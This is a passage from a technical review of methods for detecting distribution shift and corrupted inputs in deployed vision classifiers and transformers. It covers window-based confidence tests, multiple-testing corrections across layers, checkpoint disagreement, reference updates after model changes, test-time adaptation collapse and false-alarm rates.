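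### Falling confidence across a window

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) tested their detector on a vision transformer, but it uses only the model's outputs. The detector measures confidence as one minus the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and checks whether fewer images than usual reach given levels of confidence.

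From the reference set, the detector finds ten confidence thresholds that different shares of clean images reach. These shares, called coverages, run from 10% upwards. For each threshold $j$, it computes a lower bound $b_j$ on the coverage among clean images in general. The bound is very close to the target when the reference set is large. In a new window, the detector measures the actual coverage $\hat c_j$ and averages the shortfalls:

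$$V=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(0,\;b_j-\hat c_j).$$

For example, there might be only three thresholds, with bounds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If the window's coverages are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the shortfalls are 0, 0.2 and 0.1, and $V$ is 0.1.

The detector stores only ten pairs of numbers, so its running time doesn't grow with the reference set. In a simulated test with a million reference images, it took 0.0005 seconds per window, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests on the softmax outputs.

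However, the alarm threshold needs more care than Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave it. Their bounds apply to clean images in general, but the coverage of a small window varies by chance. A clean window of ten images falls short of 50% coverage about 38% of the time. They compute a p-value with a t-test that treats every combination of image and threshold as a separate observation, although an image that reaches a strict threshold also reaches all the easier ones. An operator would do better to compute $V$ on many clean windows and set the alarm threshold from those values.

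Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 ImageNet validation images as the reference set and drew the windows from the other 1,000. They repeated this for 15 random splits with ResNet-50, MobileNetV3-S (a small convolutional network) and ViT-T (a very small vision transformer). The shifts were Gaussian noise, rotations of 5 to 25 degrees, zooming out, two kinds of adversarial change, ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find hard) and ImageNet-O (photographs of unknown classes). They did not use ImageNet-C, and Gaussian noise is the only one of its 15 corruptions they tried.

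The next table gives the ViT-T results in percent over these shifts. The power columns are 100% minus FPR95, because this study counts clean windows as positive. (The results table labels this measure a true negative rate, but the text defines it as FPR95.)

| Window size | Coverage, AUROC | Coverage, power | KS on softmax, AUROC | KS on softmax, power | KS on final embedding, AUROC | MMD on final embedding, AUROC |
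|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 44 | 62 | 41 | 68 | 61 |
| 20 | 91 | 53 | 85 | 59 | 76 | 74 |
| 50 | 94 | 75 | 82 | 58 | 82 | 82 |
| 100 | 95 | 85 | 90 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| 200 | 97 | 84 | 88 | 78 | 81 | 82 |
| 500 | 98 | 91 | 95 | 89 | 76 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 94 | 84 | 77 |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues stress the coverage detector's higher AUROC on small windows. With ten images, it leads KS on the softmax outputs by 27 points. At a 5% false alarm rate, however, its power is only three points higher than that of KS with ten images, and it is lower with 20. Its advantage is clearer with 50 images. Estimates at a 5% false alarm rate are coarse with 15 splits, so the small differences mean little.

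The tests on the final embedding barely improve beyond 50 images, but how well they work seems to depend on the shift. In the results for single shifts, which were published for ResNet-50, MMD on the embedding reached an AUROC of 96% on ImageNet-O with windows of ten images, against 61% for coverage. On images zoomed out to 90% of their size, with windows of 500, it reached only 31%, against 94% for coverage. If each split supplied one clean and one shifted window, chance alone would give each of these figures a standard deviation of up to about 11 points, but the 63-point gap on the zoomed-out images is too large to dismiss as chance.

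The ImageNet-O result is probably due to how the dataset's photographs were selected. A ResNet-50 classifies them with high confidence even though its training data did not include their classes, which puts a detector that responds to low confidence at a disadvantage. More generally, the coverage statistic misses any shift that does not lower confidence. In the satellite-image encoders that Lehmann and colleagues studied, confidence hardly reflected how far corruption had moved an image's representation, so a coverage detector would be a poor choice for such networks.

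The averages for ViT-T also combine shifts of very different severity. The weakest adversarial change lowered the model's accuracy by about three points, while the strongest noise lowered it from 75% to 0.6%. A window test should detect such strong noise easily, so including it raises the average without showing how soon the detector would pick up a lens starting to fog.

### Recent tests on transformer embeddings

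In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested windows of 16, 32 or 64 aerial photographs for shift, applying standard monitoring software to the final embeddings of two ResNets and a ViT-B/16. The networks were trained on one collection of aerial scenes, and the windows came from two others with matching classes. The shift lowered the ViT's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.3% on one collection and from 98.8% to 91.5% on the other.

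For ResNet-18, detection generally improved with window size, and the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of KS, did well even with 16 images. Single-image detectors on the same network reached an AUROC of only 71% to 77%. But Almansour and Tonguz measured only how often the window tests fired on shifted images. Without false alarm rates, these results can't show which test is best, because a test that always fired would score 100%. Almansour and Tonguz also acknowledge that the two collections differ in location, camera and much else.

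*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) has a cleaner design for detecting corruption, though it tests single images rather than batches. It describes a ViT-B trained so that the length of a clean image's 256-number embedding should follow a known statistical distribution. An image gets a low p-value if its embedding is too short for that distribution, and the test needs no reference set. It detected strong corruptions of ImageNet photographs but missed minor ones.

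Averaging embedding lengths over a window of images might detect some of the minor shifts. Under the ideal distribution, lengths average 16.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. At a 5% false alarm rate, a single embedding has to be about 1.15 shorter than average to raise an alarm, but the mean length of 100 independent embeddings has to be only about 0.12 shorter. A test this sensitive would also respond to small departures from the ideal distribution among clean images, so the operator would need a reference set after all.

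MMD on transformer features can also help identify a corruption. *Robust-GCD* (2026) compares new images with images that carry known corruptions at known severities, and picks the corruption and severity with the smallest MMD in the feature space of a frozen DINO network. This needs no clean copies of the new images. The method always picks a match, even if the real fault is not on the list, so it suits diagnosis after an alarm better than detection.

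### The cost of testing every layer

Almost all of these window tests use the outputs or the final embedding. The exception is MAGDiff, which used layers as far back as the third-last dense layer on MNIST and FashionMNIST. An operator monitoring all 12 blocks of ViT-Base would have to allow for 12 chances of a false alarm.

If the 12 tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean window would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted rate for each layer to 0.05/12, or 0.42%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%.

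A transformer's layers are correlated because the residual connection carries most of an image's vector from one block to the next. A clean window that looks unusual at layer 6 by chance will probably look unusual at layer 7 too. False alarms at different layers therefore tend to occur in the same windows, so fewer windows have a false alarm than if the layers were independent. The table shows this effect for normally distributed statistics, with the same correlation between every pair of layers and an alarm for high values only.

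| Correlation between layers | Any false alarm, each layer at 5% | Any false alarm, each layer at 0.42% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% |

The Bonferroni correction still limits false alarms when layers are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary, which reduces power. A single test on 100 images has 91% power to detect the earlier example of mild corruption, which raises the average score by 0.3 standard deviations. If the corruption shows at only one of the 12 layers, the correction lowers the power of that layer's test to 64%. Getting back to 91% takes about 177 images.

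A permutation test can recover part of the lost power. We shuffle images between the reference set and the window, keeping each image's 12 vectors together to preserve the correlation between layers. After each shuffle, we compute the statistic at every layer, put the 12 values on a common scale and record the largest. The threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. At a correlation of 0.9, the power in the example rises from 64% to about 82% at the same window size.

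Extra layers reduce the power of KS tests on separate features much less, because a single layer already requires correcting for 768 tests. Going from one layer to 12 raises the number of tests to 9,216, but detecting the same gap then takes only about 24% more images.

Another way to avoid the correction for layers is to reduce each image's whole trajectory to one number and test that number once per window. The transition surprise score of De la Jara and colleagues is such a number and could be averaged over a window. However, a disturbance confined to one transition would then have to stand out against the ordinary variation of the other ten.

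## Representation change over training steps and model updates

The detectors described so far compare images under one fixed set of weights, but training and every later model update change those weights. Some researchers use the changes during training to judge individual predictions, since a prediction that settled late or kept changing may be wrong. For someone monitoring a deployed model, though, weight changes are mainly a nuisance, because they move the representation of every image, including clean ones.

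### When an answer settles

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured the layer at which a trained network's prediction settles. At each layer, from the input to the softmax output, they assigned the new image the most common class among the 30 training images with the nearest vectors. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every assigned class matches the network's final prediction. For example, if the classes at six successive layers, numbered from 0, are wolf, dog, wolf, dog, dog, dog, and the network's final prediction is dog, the prediction depth is 3, not 1, because the class changes back to wolf at layer 2.

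Prediction depth can be computed from the finished network alone. Its counterpart in training is the iteration learned, the first training step from which the network's answer for an image stays the same until the end. Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG16 (another convolutional network) and a plain feedforward network on four collections of small images. For images with a low prediction depth, the network's answers tended to settle early in training. These answers were also more often correct and more often matched those of networks trained from other random starting points. An operator who has no saved copies of the network from training could therefore get some of the same information from the finished network's layers.

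A low depth does not guarantee a correct answer. Baldock and colleagues describe images that look like a different class, such as birds flying against a blue sky that resemble aeroplanes. The votes for these images agree from an early layer, and the answer is nearly always wrong. Blur could have the same effect if it removed the details that distinguish a dog from a wolf. The vote at every layer might then be for wolf, and the depth would not reveal the error.

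Intermediate votes can also correct errors. For 100 selected CIFAR-10 images, the vote at layer 4 of ResNet-18 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. Baldock and colleagues chose images with a high depth when left out of training and a low depth when included with their labels. The result is hard to use in practice because that selection can't be made for a new, unlabelled image.

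### Disagreement among saved checkpoints

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, use the training history directly. They save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and run each new image through all of them. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the checkpoint at time $t$ predicts a different class from the final network, and 0 if it agrees. With time scaled to run from 0 to 1, their main score is

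$$s_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{\sum_t v_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t},\qquad v_t=1-t^k.$$

The method accepts the final answer if the score is above a threshold or if no checkpoint disagrees. A simpler version uses the smallest $v_t$ among the disagreeing checkpoints, so it depends only on when the last disagreement occurred. That timing varies by chance between training runs, and averaging $v_t$ gave better results.

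The average has a flaw, however. Take ten checkpoints and $k=1$. If an image's only disagreement is at checkpoint 8, its score is 0.2. If another image disagrees at checkpoints 1 to 8, its score is 0.55, so the method treats it as safer despite seven additional disagreements. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a later account of the method, replaces the average with a sum over the $T$ checkpoints:

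$$g(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k a_t.$$

Higher values now mean more risk. With $k=1$, the two images score 0.8 and 3.6, which puts them in the right order. Values of $k$ between 1 and 3 worked best.

Both versions find ordinary mistakes well. In the 2022 experiments, VGG16 misclassified 6.07% of CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the percentage of errors among the images that remain after each method rejects the riskiest ones. Unlike the other methods, which work with an ordinary network, self-adaptive training changes how the network learns.

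| Rejection score | CIFAR-10, 10% rejected | ImageNet, 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.07 | 24.2 |
| Checkpoint disagreement | 1.83 | 18.0 |
| Self-adaptive training | 1.90 | 18.4 |
| Softmax probability | 2.78 | 21.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.93 | – |

These results concern clean test images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* adds a preliminary test on shifted ones. The checkpoint score of a ResNet-18 separated CIFAR images from photographs of house numbers and from adversarial images. The house numbers differ from CIFAR images in class as well as appearance, so this result is little evidence that the score would detect blur or noise. The adversarial images are even weaker evidence. The attack targeted the final network, so earlier checkpoints may have disagreed simply because it was not designed to fool them. According to the paper, further research must establish whether the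 approach detects shifted images reliably.

Disagreement between checkpoints may also fail to reveal errors on corrupted images, because all the checkpoints come from one training run on the same clean photographs and may share a weakness. If none of them has learned to recognise a dog in fog, they could all predict the same wrong class. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* notes that in very large networks, or with some learning-rate schedules, late checkpoints may also be almost identical and rarely disagree.

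The method also requires a lot of storage and computation. It performs well with 25 to 50 checkpoints, or with as few as ten when the operator wants to reject no more than 30% to 50% of images. For ViT-Base, 25 checkpoints at four bytes per weight take up about 8.6 gigabytes, and each image needs 25 forward passes instead of one. People who download a trained model often don't have its intermediate checkpoints.

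There is therefore very little direct evidence that change over training steps detects corrupted images. Baldock and colleagues tested no corrupted images and mention distribution shift only as a possible application. The checkpoint experiments compare predicted classes rather than representations, and none described here uses ImageNet-C or a similar dataset. A basic test would run clean and corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 through a transformer's checkpoints and compute $g$ for each image. It would report the AUROC for each corruption and severity, next to that of the final softmax probability. Without the softmax comparison, a good result might mean only that the final network already had low confidence on the corrupted images.

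### Corrupted labels

Research on training dynamics often uses "corruption" to mean wrong labels. In this sense, a sharp photograph of a dog labelled "wolf" is corrupted, while a foggy photograph of a dog labelled "dog" is not. The dataset names are also easy to confuse, since CIFAR-10N contains human labelling errors and CIFAR-10-C contains degraded images.

*Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding wrong labels in a training set. The method adds copies of some images with deliberately changed labels, then trains a classifier on the originals and copies together. After each pass through the data, it records whether each image's given label has the highest score. A second network sorts these records into two groups, and the deliberately mislabelled copies help identify the group with wrong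 labels.

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, study the gradients that each training image produces in the last layer. For an image with final embedding $z$, predicted probabilities $\hat p$ and label $y$, the gradient is

$$g=(\hat p-e_y)\otimes \tilde z,$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, $\tilde z$ is $z$ with an extra 1 for the bias term, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second. If the network gives dog 0.9 and wolf 0.1, the first factor is (−0.1, 0.1) when the label is dog and (0.9, −0.9) when it is wolf. The wrong label makes the gradient nine times as large, although the picture is the same.

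As a network memorises wrong labels, its gradients spread over more directions, then contract again afterwards. Bathula and Joshi measure this with the effective rank, an entropy-based count of directions. In one series, the peak effective rank rose from 28.9 with clean labels to 97.1 with 60% of labels wrong. They found the same rise and fall during training in both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

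Neither method can monitor a camera, because both require a label for every image. They could still help an operator clean the labels of a reference set before computing class averages from it.

### An alarm after a model update

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, and continual learning repeats this as data arrive. Either can change the model's representations even if the camera and scenes stay the same, and fine-tuning can also change which layer separates the classes best. If a detector still uses vectors from the old model after such a change, its reference set is out of date.

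Suppose a detector reduces each image to one number and averages these numbers over a window of 100 images. The number has a standard deviation of 2 among clean images, so the average has a standard error of 0.2. With a large reference set and a 5% false alarm rate, the detector raises an alarm when the window's average exceeds the reference average by more than 0.33. The invented values below show what might happen after a model update.

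| Images | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| New window, clear lens | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| New window, fogged lens | 11.1 | 11.7 |

The operator installs the updated model but keeps the old reference average of 10.0. A window from a clear lens now averages 11.1, so the detector raises an alarm. When the operator runs the reference images through the updated model, the reference average becomes 11.0. The difference falls to 0.1, and the alarm stops. With a fogged lens, the difference from the new reference is 0.7, and the detector still raises an alarm.

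This works because the difference from the stale reference has two parts. Write $m(\text{model}, \text{images})$ for the average score:

$$m(\text{new},\text{window})-m(\text{old},\text{ref}) = \underbrace{m(\text{new},\text{ref})-m(\text{old},\text{ref})}_{\text{model update}}+\underbrace{m(\text{new},\text{window})-m(\text{new},\text{ref})}_{\text{images}}.$$

For the fogged lens, the difference of 1.7 from the stale reference is the sum of 1.0 from the model update and 0.7 from the fog. A stale reference can also hide a real shift. If the update had lowered the reference average from 10.0 to 9.3, the fogged window would average 10.0, the same as the stale reference, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

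The operator can measure the first part directly by saving a fixed set of probe images and running the same files through both versions of the model. Any difference in scores must come from the software, because the images are identical. A small set is enough to reveal a change, since differences between scenes cancel out. The files should pass through the whole system, including resizing, because an update may change that step too. Probe images can't reveal a fogged lens, so the operator still needs to compare the new window with the recomputed reference.

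Running the new window through the old model is another check. In the example, fog raises the old model's average by 1.1 but the updated model's by only 0.7. The images changed equally in both cases, so the updated model responds less to fog, perhaps because its new training data included foggy pictures.

Recomputing the reference requires the original images, not just their vectors or averages. More elaborate detectors need more than new averages. Transition surprise, for example, would need new class routes, a retrained predictor and new error scales. CKA between the two versions does not show whether the old reference remains valid, because CKA is unaffected by rotations, which could put new images far from the old class averages.

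### Models that adapt while in use

In test-time adaptation, the model may change with every batch, so any stored reference soon becomes outdated. The changes can also ruin the classifier. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark to test adaptation over long periods.

Every CCC image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. As one weakens in steps of a quarter of a severity level, the other strengthens. To keep the difficulty steady, Press and colleagues first measured a fixed ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images under every combination of two corruptions and two strengths, more than 463 million images in all. They then chose paths through these combinations that kept its accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2% for the easy, medium and hard versions. Each version has nine runs of 7.5 million images, combining three speeds of change with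 three orders of corruptions.

Many adaptation methods, like the online step of Drift-TTA, make the model more confident by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation. With ResNet-50, six published methods collapsed on the CCC benchmark, one of them only on the medium and hard versions. EATA, which penalises weights for moving far from their original values, did not collapse with ResNet-50 but did with ViT-B/16. This collapse did not appear on an older benchmark one-tenth as long, where EATA reached 44.4% accuracy and the unadapted ViT 40.1%.

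RDumb, the method the paper is named after, adapts with a similar entropy loss but without that penalty. It restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Network and CCC version | No adaptation | EATA | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, medium | 17.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, medium | 42.0 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| ViT-B/16, hard | 22.0 | 8.6 | 23.8 |
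| Swin, medium | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Swin, hard | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

Resets help because models gain accuracy from adaptation faster than they later lose it. In tests on single corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined slowly. Even with resets, RDumb was less accurate than the unadapted Swin transformer on the hard version.

Press and colleagues also looked for signs of collapse in the weights. Without resets, the weights grew very large, but only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size gave no early warning. Confidence is unlikely to give one either, because the adaptation is designed to raise it. A detector that relies on a drop in the adapted model's confidence could therefore miss both the corruption and the collapse.

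Later work questions the fixed reset schedule more than the need for resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that one interval is unlikely to suit every case. The averages in the table include those drops, but an operator may also care about how low accuracy falls. The same paper points out that Press and colleagues tested only common corruptions, and it reports similar long-term failures on other kinds of shift. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also uses CCC and compares its own reset scheme with RDumb.

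*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions, or a divergence between prediction distributions, indicates drift. This raised accuracy by two to three points over RDumb on the medium version of CCC, in nine runs of one million images each. The entropy and divergence are computed from the model's outputs, which change when either the images or the weights change, but a reset can undo only the change in the weights.

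An operator can still detect a shift in the images by running a frozen copy of the original model alongside the adapting one. The frozen copy's reference set stays valid however much the other model changes, but each monitored image needs a second pass. Comparing the two models on fixed probe images shows how much adaptation has changed the representations. Labelled probe images, both clean and corrupted, would also show whether accuracy has begun to fall.

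## Telling shift from ordinary variation, and harmful shift from harmless

A network with fixed weights produces different representations for two clean photographs, so a drift value means little without a measure of how much representations vary across ordinary images. A drift that clearly exceeds this variation may still be harmless, because some real shifts don't reduce the model's accuracy.

### Baselines for drift

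An operator can measure ordinary variation in five ways, each of which guards against a different mistake.

| Baseline | What to compare | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | Random pairs from the reference set | Calling a drift large when any two photographs differ as much |
| Images of one class | Random pairs with the same label | Calling a drift small because a dog and a bus differ more |
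| Harmless edits | Images and copies cropped by a few pixels | Treating every change in the vectors as damage |
| Changed class mix | Reference windows with other class proportions | Mistaking more foxes for fog |
| Neighbouring frames | Successive frames from a fixed camera with a clean lens | Mistaking a passing cloud for a fault |

Drift looks small when compared with the distance between random images, because that distance includes the differences between classes. Suppose the variance of the representations, summed over all dimensions, is 1 within each class and 3 between the class averages, for a total of 4. The mean squared distance between two random images is twice the total variance, or 8, while for two images of the same class it is 2. Taking square roots gives typical distances of 2.83 and 1.41. A corruption that moves every representation by 1.7 causes drift equal to 60% of the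 typical distance between random images, but 120% of the typical distance within a class.

These distances ignore direction. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, a displacement of 0.3 counted for about ten times as much vertically as horizontally. Two random clean images in that example are about 0.8 apart on average, so a displacement of 0.3 in any direction is less than 40% of the usual distance. The baseline shows whether a paired drift is large, but not whether a detector could find it without the clean copy.

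With a fixed camera, the previous frame is a rough substitute for the clean copy because it shows nearly the same scene. Comparing the two can reveal a sudden fault, such as mud on the lens, but not a slow one. If neighbouring clean frames differ by 0.05 and condensation adds 0.001 per frame, no frame stands out from the one before it, although condensation has moved the representation by 1 after 1,000 frames. Comparing each frame with one from the previous day would pick up the condensation, but also changes in light and in the animals present, so the ordinary range for that comparison has to come from clean frames taken a day apart.

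### Control drift in vision-language models

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested simple image edits on vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. They compared paired drift, the cosine distance between an edited image and its unedited copy, with control drift, the distance between the unedited image and randomly chosen other images.

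Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, summarises the comparison. A value near 0 means the two averages are close relative to the spread, and a large negative value means the edit moved the representation much less than a change of image would.

In Qwen3-VL-2B, the main model in the study, mean control drift was 0.228. Writing text on the image caused a mean drift of 0.177 ($d$ = −0.34), and cropping or padding by up to 16 pixels caused a drift of about 0.010 ($d$ = −3.77). The table compares this model with Gemma-3-4B, giving drift as a percentage of each model's control drift. The other columns give the percentage of edited images for which the model changed its answer.

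| Edit | Qwen drift | Qwen answers changed | Gemma drift | Gemma answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move sideways by up to 16 pixels | 4.1 | 6.2 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Crop or pad by up to 16 pixels | 4.6 | 6.5 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Shrink to 90% and resize back | 4.8 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Rotate by 30 degrees | 8.8 | 12.2 | 20 | 17.3 |
| Text overlay | 77.7 | 19.2 | 18 | 20.3 |

Qwen kept its answer on 81% of the images with overlays, even though overlays caused a large average drift of 0.177. Cropping or padding caused little drift but still changed 6.5% of answers. However, the overlay average includes the cases where the answer changed, and the standard deviation was about 0.20. Cosine distance cannot be negative, so with a spread this wide, some overlays must have caused a drift of at least 0.4, while many others probably caused very little.

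The overlays also differed from lens damage because they contained phrases such as "Answer is B", which named an option the model had not chosen. Random characters in a box of the same size changed only 6.4% of answers, and an empty box changed 4.3%. Most of the effect therefore came from the meaning of the words, so a smear covering the same area would probably have changed far fewer answers.

Measured drift also depends on which vectors are compared. The figures in the table use vectors from the last layer of the language model, averaged over the words of a freely phrased answer, so a change in wording changes them even if the image encoder's output hardly moves. When Qwen had to select one of the listed options, average drift under overlays was only 0.037, although control drift (the drift between unrelated images) may also be smaller there. In Gemma, drift under overlays was far below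 control drift even with free answers ($d$ = −6.88), so overlay drift close to control drift is not a general property of these models.

Wani and colleagues suggest that pairs from the same category would be a stricter control, but they measured neither these pairs nor drift on a corruption suite. In a small supplementary test on 100 images, Gaussian blur changed 8.0% of Qwen's answers, JPEG compression 7.4% and Gaussian noise 2.9%, while brightness and contrast changes altered at most 1.8%. These figures cover only answers, so the drift that blur or noise causes in a vision transformer, as a share of control drift, has yet to be measured.

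### One image against a window of 100

In the earlier example, a mild corruption raised the average score by 0.3 standard deviations. The AUROC for a single image was only 0.58, but the power to detect the shift rose from 9% with one image to 91% with 100 independent images.

Averaging over $n$ images leaves the difference at 0.3 but reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore has power

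$$\Phi\left(0.3\sqrt{n}-1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the corruption raised the mean by only 0.1, 91% power would take 900 images.

Images from one camera are rarely independent, because they share the weather, the time of day and often the same animals. If every pair of images in a window has correlation $\rho$, their average varies as much as the average of

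$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent images. The table applies this formula to the window of 100. The third column gives the real false alarm rate if the operator sets a 5% threshold as though the images were independent. The last column gives the power after correcting the threshold.

| Correlation | Effective number of images | False alarms, uncorrected threshold | Power, corrected threshold |
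|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 12% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41% | 11% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of the window. Adding more images from the same afternoon won't restore it, because the effective number of images cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10 here.

Spacing the images out can help when the correlation between them fades with time. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring frames and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, 100 consecutive frames are equivalent to about six independent images. Taking every 30th frame until there are 100 raises this to about 92, but the window then covers 30 times as long.

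A permutation test needs a similar correction. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) uses mammography exams that each contain four images, and keeps the four together both when drawing windows and when shuffling images between the reference set and the window. Shuffling single images would have treated four views of one patient as four patients and inflated the false alarm rate. For a fixed camera, the equivalent is to shuffle whole hours or days of frames.

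### Why most alarms may be false

Rare shifts lead to mostly false alarms for windows, just as they do for single images. If a share $\pi$ of windows is shifted, the power is $P$ and the false alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi P}{\pi P+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If a detector has 91% power and a 5% false alarm rate, 67% of its alarms are correct when one window in ten is shifted, 16% when one in 100 is, and 2% when one in 1,000 is. An operator who receives 50 alarms for every real shift will probably stop checking them.

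A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms correct but detects fewer shifts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the same window of 100 independent images detects the mild corruption only 46% of the time, but 82% of alarms are correct when one window in 100 is shifted. Bringing the detection rate back to 91% takes a window of about 220 images.

Another option is to require alarms in two successive windows, because a dirty lens stays dirty. If the windows are independent apart from the fault, two false alarms in a row occur only 0.25% of the time. The two windows still detect 83% of persistent faults, and about 77% of the double alarms are correct at the same rate of faults. Fog that lasts into the second window would add correct alarms, but a lasting harmless change, such as a new season, would add false ones.

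### Separating a changed class mix from a changed image

A change in the mix of classes can produce the same statistics as fog. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.95 on deer and 0.80 on foxes. When the share of deer falls from a half to a tenth, average confidence falls from 0.875 to 0.815. Fog that lowered the confidence on every image by 0.06 would give the same average.

The right response to a shift depends on its type. An operator can often correct for label shift by recalibrating the classifier's outputs, without retraining. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same correction can badly damage calibration under covariate shift, when the images themselves change. They therefore designed a method that distinguishes label shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two, without labels for the new images.

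The method first compares the window with the reference set in two ways, using KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs and MMD on the features of an encoder trained without labels. If either result is significant after correction for multiple tests, the method estimates the new class mix. Let $w_i$ be class $i$'s share in the window divided by its share in the reference set. (The paper first defines this ratio the other way up, but its later formulas use it in this form.) For a window of $m$ images, the estimate is

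$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_i\left|P_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_x\frac{\hat p(i\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,\hat p(j\mid x)}\right|^2,$$

where $\hat p(i\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$. For a classifier that is always certain and correct, the formula reduces to counting. In the example, deer fall from 50% to 10% and foxes rise from 50% to 90%, so the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8.

Next, the method resamples the reference set to match the estimated mix, here one deer for every nine foxes, and compares the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the method reports label shift. If it remains, the images have changed, and the method uses the outputs to check whether the class mix has changed too. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports a mixed shift. Otherwise, it reports covariate shift alone.

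Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, repeating each test 200 times. The method correctly identified label shift in 85% of cases on average with 500 images, and in 95% with 1,000. It identified changes of scanner or image source in 89% of cases with about 500 images. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and the method got 85% of them right with 1,000 images.

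The experiments also show why one type of feature is not enough. Tests on softmax outputs were best for label shift, but with 250 mammography exams they detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature-based tests detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output-based tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients. For such subtle shifts, encoders trained without labels also outperformed the classifier's final features. A classifier learns to ignore differences irrelevant to its task, so its representations may not reveal them well. The comparison used only the last layer of each encoder, so earlier layers of the classifier might have done better.

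The class-mix estimate is the method's weak point under strong corruptions, because it assumes that the images of each class look the same as before. Suppose fog makes a classifier label a fifth of the deer as foxes. A window with equal numbers of each animal would appear to contain 40% deer and 60% foxes. Resampling the reference set to that mix may make its outputs match the window's, and the result would be a false finding that the class mix had changed. The medical tests covered differences in scanners, image sources and patient groups rather than graded blur or noise, and most of the networks were ResNet-50s.

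Even a correct report of covariate shift does not establish that a camera is faulty. Roschewitz and colleagues class a change in the proportion of female patients as covariate shift, and they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish it from a change of scanner. With a wildlife camera, the shift might similarly come from a higher proportion of young deer rather than a dirty lens.

### Testing again and again

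An operator who tests an independent window every hour at a 5% false alarm rate will get a false alarm about every 20 hours. The chance of at least one in a day is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%.

Rechecking a sample as it grows also raises the chance of at least one error. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream with a known mean and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it met that target. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

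Correcting for an unlimited number of tests is possible, but it makes later tests much less sensitive. One scheme gives test number $i$ a share $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ of the permitted false alarm rate, and these shares add up to 1. If the permitted rate is 5%, the first test gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The scheme also does not account for the overlap between successive samples, so it is stricter than necessary.

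A sequential test controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One way to construct it is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, starting with a capital of 1 and betting on each new image at odds that are fair if there is no shift. If there is no shift, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check after every image and raise the alarm as soon as the capital reaches 20.

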